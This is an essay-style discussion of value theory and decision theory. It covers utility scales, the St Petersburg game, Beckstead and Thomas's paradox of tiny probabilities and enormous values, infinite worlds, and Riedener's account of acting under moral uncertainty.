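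For lotteries over sums of money, different choices of unit lead to well-known rival rules. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities have the same range. Shifts between other prizes give weighted sums like Harsanyi's. If the unit instead scales the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor, the comparable utilities are logarithms, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original utilities. Adding and multiplying can favor different options. For example, utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a higher sum than 0.5 and 0.5, but a lower product (0.18 against 0.25). Caradonna and Raines show that if a group's preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones.

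A planner can consistently treat different people's utilities as being on one scale without claiming that they measure how people really feel. Choosing the unit is therefore a moral decision. If the unit is a pound, an extra pound counts the same for a beggar as for a millionaire, which many people who want to compare well-being would deny.

### Does value have a limit?

If value has no upper limit, some possible prize is worth more than 10¹¹. A one-in-a-billion chance of it is then worth more than 100, so anyone who maximises expected value should give up a guaranteed 100 for that chance. However good the guaranteed option is, there is some prize for which this holds.

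A more extreme example is the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The game has a 1/2ⁿ chance of ending on toss n and paying £2ⁿ, so each possible number of tosses adds £1 to the average prize, making it infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. If the value of money is its logarithm, a player with no other money should value the game at only £4. But if the prizes grow faster, as e to the power 2ⁿ pounds, their logarithms are 2ⁿ and the average value is infinite again. Another objection is that no casino can pay unlimited prizes. With a limit of 2³⁰ pounds, a little over a billion, the average prize is only £31. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) reports that most explanations now rely on a limit,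 either to the number of tosses or to utility itself. Limiting the tosses explains why people won't pay much for the actual game, but it doesn't help if we imagine the prizes as amounts of value instead of money.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits unlimited utilities because their lotteries have finitely many outcomes. If we add the St Petersburg game, their continuity axiom fails. The game is better than a prize of 10, which is better than nothing, so the axiom requires some mixture of the game and nothing to be exactly as good as the prize. But any mixture that includes a chance of the game has an infinite average, so it is better than the prize.

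The game also leads to strange choices. Suppose a player can return her prize and play again for a fee of 1 unit. Whatever she has won is finite, so she always accepts. She therefore prefers playing again to every possible result of the first game, even though the second game is the same except for the fee.

A limit on value avoids these problems. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes Robert Aumann's argument for such a limit. If utilities were unlimited, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of winning it, even though they would die if they lost. It is hard to believe that such a prize exists.

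Putting an upper limit on value also has odd results. Let the value of *x* units of happiness be 1 − 2⁻ˣ. The first unit is worth 0.5 and the second 0.25. After 20 units, less than a millionth of the scale is left. Someone with 20 units shouldn't accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, however large the possible gain. And if the function measures all the happiness in the universe, the importance of helping somebody here depends on how many happy beings there are in distant galaxies.

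### The devil's tickets

One might hope to find a theory between these extremes. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that there isn't one. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then keeps making the same kind of offer, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999:

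| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10 to the power 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement. If each one is, then by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first, though it almost certainly gives her nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this *reckless*. They call a theory *timid* if it implies that one of the trades is not an improvement, so that an enormous gain does not justify a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, but then no value function could represent it. Expected value is reckless if value has no limit, and timid if it has one.

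A popular reply is to ignore very small probabilities. If the threshold is one in a million, the 13,809th trade takes the chance below it, and the ticket becomes worthless. This is a form of timidity, because the previous ticket was only slightly more likely to work. It also makes the value of a lottery depend on how we describe it. If a lottery has ten million equally likely prizes and we list each one separately, every prize falls below the threshold. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the same idea to the trades, treating the small drop in probability at each step as below the threshold. But many such drops can add up to almost certain failure.

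The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues instead that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives absurd results for huge values, since they managed without it for almost all of history. This may well be good practical advice, but it doesn't remove the paradox, because the dying person still has to accept all the trades or refuse one, whether or not she uses a formula.

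Timidity seems the easier result to accept, at least when the prize is more years of one person's life, since few people value extra years in proportion to how many they get. It is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives, because the last person saved has as much to lose as the first.

### Goods that no amount of a lesser good outweighs

Some philosophers think that certain goods, such as virtue, are worth more than any amount of pleasure. We can represent this *lexical* priority with pairs of numbers, as we did for liberty and wealth. Hurka finds such claims hard to accept. If virtue has this priority, a virtuous person in unending agony has an overwhelmingly good life, and becoming slightly less virtuous in exchange for ecstasy would make that life worse.

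Risk makes lexical priority even more demanding, as it did for people who would never risk death for $10. If a higher good had lexical priority over pleasure, pleasure would hardly ever affect a decision, because most acts change the chances of the higher good at least slightly.

Ordinary numbers can represent a weaker priority of a higher good over a lesser one. Suppose the higher good comes in whole units worth 1 each, and *n* units of the lesser good are worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. No amount of the lesser good is then worth as much as one unit of the higher. But one unit of the lesser good for certain is worth 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 that a one-in-four chance of a unit of the higher good is worth. Someone can therefore hold that no number of mild pleasures outweighs a human life and still accept small risks to life for the sake of pleasure. The drawback is that further pleasures soon add almost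 no value, as with any upper limit on value.

### Infinite worlds

If the universe contains infinitely many people, adding up their well-being may not work. When everyone has a good life at level 1, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if everyone moves up to level 2. When some lives are good and others bad, there may be no total, because the result can depend on the order in which we count people, which never happens with a finite population. Suppose infinitely many people are at 1 and infinitely many at −1. If we count them alternately, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we count two happy people for every unhappy one, it grows without limit, though we eventually count the same people.

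The difficulty arises even without sums. Suppose there is one person for each whole number, positive, negative and zero. In the first world, everyone from 0 upwards is at level 1 and everyone else is at level 0. The second world is the same except that person 0 is at level 0. The first world should be better, because it is better for person 0 and worse for nobody. But we can turn the first world into the second by giving each person the level of the person numbered one lower. If it doesn't matter who has which level, the worlds are equally good. These two principles are compatible for finite populations, but here we have to restrict one of them.

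One repair is to add up value in a fixed order, usually by time, and call one world better than another if its running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. This ranks a world where everyone is at 2 above one where everyone is at 1, but the ranking can depend heavily on the order chosen. For example, infinitely many people might live forever and start out happy, with the first becoming miserable for good on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. On every day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are miserable, but each person has finitely many happy days followed by endless misery. This world looks wonderful when judged day by day but terrible when judged person by person.

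Another repair is to *discount* later well-being. If each year counts for 99% as much as the year before, a constant well-being of 1 per year adds up to 100 over an infinite future. Discounting makes the sums finite as long as well-being doesn't grow too quickly, but it also makes a person's agony matter less merely because it comes later.

We can also give up completeness. If two worlds differ for only finitely many people, we can add up the differences and ignore everyone else. This keeps the most obvious comparisons and leaves many others unsettled.

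Finally, we can use a number system that contains infinite numbers. In *nonstandard* arithmetic, an infinite number *ω* is smaller than *ω* + 1, and half of *ω* is smaller than *ω*. This helps us compare lotteries. If heaven is worth ordinary infinity, any chance of it is worth just as much, so a plan with a 1% chance of heaven is as good as one with a 99% chance. If heaven is worth *ω*, the second plan is better. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* also points out that infinite utilities can be bounded, since a scale can have an infinite number at the top. Aumann's argument therefore doesn't exclude them. But we still have to choose which infinite number to give a world with infinitely many people, and this usually requires fixing an order or some equally arbitrary way of grouping the people.

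Giving up completeness seems the least arbitrary of these repairs, but it leaves unresolved many of the comparisons that made infinite worlds a problem.

### Uncertainty about the theory of value

The disagreements so far are a good reason not to be certain of any one theory. Riedener considers someone called Raphael, who has one pill. He can relieve Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of Baldwin, a donkey. Raphael thinks it more likely than not that only human well-being matters, but he isn't sure. Suppose he gives this theory a probability of 0.7, and a theory on which animals matter too a probability of 0.3:

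| | Only humans matter (0.7) | Animals matter too (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Martha | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help Baldwin | 0 | 10 | 3 |

If he maximises expected value across the theories, he should help Baldwin. On a rival view, *My Favourite Theory*, he should follow the more probable theory and help Martha. That view leaves out how much is at stake on each theory, which we would not do when uncertain about facts.

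Riedener derives the expected-value rule from axioms. His domain contains lotteries over pairs of a theory and an outcome, such as "animals matter and Baldwin recovers". He makes three assumptions:

- Each theory's ranking of ordinary lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- So does the ranking of lotteries over pairs, which expresses what is better in light of the uncertainty.
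- If two such lotteries give the theories the same probabilities, and one lottery is at least as good according to every theory with a probability above zero, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better according to one of them, it is better overall.

The second assumption implies that each pair has a utility and that the overall ranking orders lotteries by their average utility. The third assumption implies that the overall ranking agrees with a given theory among lotteries on which that theory is certain to be true. The utilities of the pairs that contain the theory therefore represent its ranking. The result has the same structure as Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people.

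To get from utilities to value, Riedener defines a difference in value on one theory as equal to a difference on another if the two count the same in deciding what is better under uncertainty. For example, if both theories have a probability of 1/2 and it would be equally good to help Martha or Baldwin, then Martha's advantage on the first theory is as large as Baldwin's on the second.

The domain has to include some peculiar lotteries, such as a button that helps a donkey if animals matter and a human if they don't. Riedener argues that comparing such a button with other options at least makes sense, because a demon who knew the true theory could build one.

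### Can we compare units between theories?

Raphael's table assumes that relieving Martha's headache is worth the same on both theories. If we divide every number in the second column by ten, that theory's ranking stays the same. But helping Martha is now worth 0.73 and helping Baldwin 0.3, so Raphael should help Martha.

Many philosophers doubt that any fact determines the right scale. Broome compares averaging the values that total and average utilitarianism assign to averaging a distance and a speed, because the first theory measures well-being and the second measures well-being per person. James Hudson imagines someone who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only good. She is certain that one of them is worthless in itself, so she can hardly believe that they have a common measure.

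Riedener's definition gives such comparisons a meaning but doesn't determine which are true. To use it, Raphael must already know what is better in light of his uncertainty, which is what he wanted to find out. Riedener accepts that this shifts the question without answering it, and examines several proposals for what could settle it.

One way to assign numbers is to give every theory of value the same range, or the same spread of values. Suppose somebody is sure that pleasure can add up to 10 to the value of the world, but unsure whether beauty can add another 10. If we give both theories the same range, a given pleasure counts for only half as much on the theory that includes beauty. It would be more natural to keep the value of pleasure fixed and conclude that more is at stake if beauty matters too.

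Christian Tarsney explains this by a further fact about value, that pleasure would be just as valuable whether or not beauty was valuable too. This is plausible for theories that overlap, but it doesn't help with theories that have nothing in common. Jacob Ross suggests comparing the strength of the feelings that would be fitting under each theory, such as how disappointed we should be about a loss. Riedener objects that two people could agree on the relative importance of everything while one felt twice as strongly about all of it. That person would be more emotional, but it is hard to see what fact about value either would have got wrong.

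His best argument against complete scepticism starts by supposing we are 99% sure that animal welfare matters, and 1% sure that only human welfare does. We can give a million animals long, happy lives instead of long lives of torture, but doing so will give one person a hangnail. It would clearly be better to help the animals, although one theory implies otherwise. So the theories must be comparable to some extent. Riedener suggests that norms about what it is reasonable to believe determine the comparisons.

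The case shows that refusing all comparisons goes too far. But it doesn't support precise exchange rates, because helping the animals would be better on almost any scale. For closer cases, one could use a range of scales, as we used a range of weights for law and music, and accept that some options aren't comparable.

Maximising expected value across theories also brings back the problem of size. Suppose Raphael thinks there is one chance in a billion that some strange theory is true, and on that theory an act is 10¹² times as important as relieving Martha's headache. The strange theory then determines his decision. A lexical theory causes a different problem, because it violates the continuity axiom that Riedener's derivation needs.

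Raphael may also doubt that he should maximise expected value across theories, and consider My Favourite Theory instead. He would then need a way to compare theories about uncertainty. Riedener concedes that his argument is far more limited at that level, and that we may not even be able to state the rival views in an interesting way.
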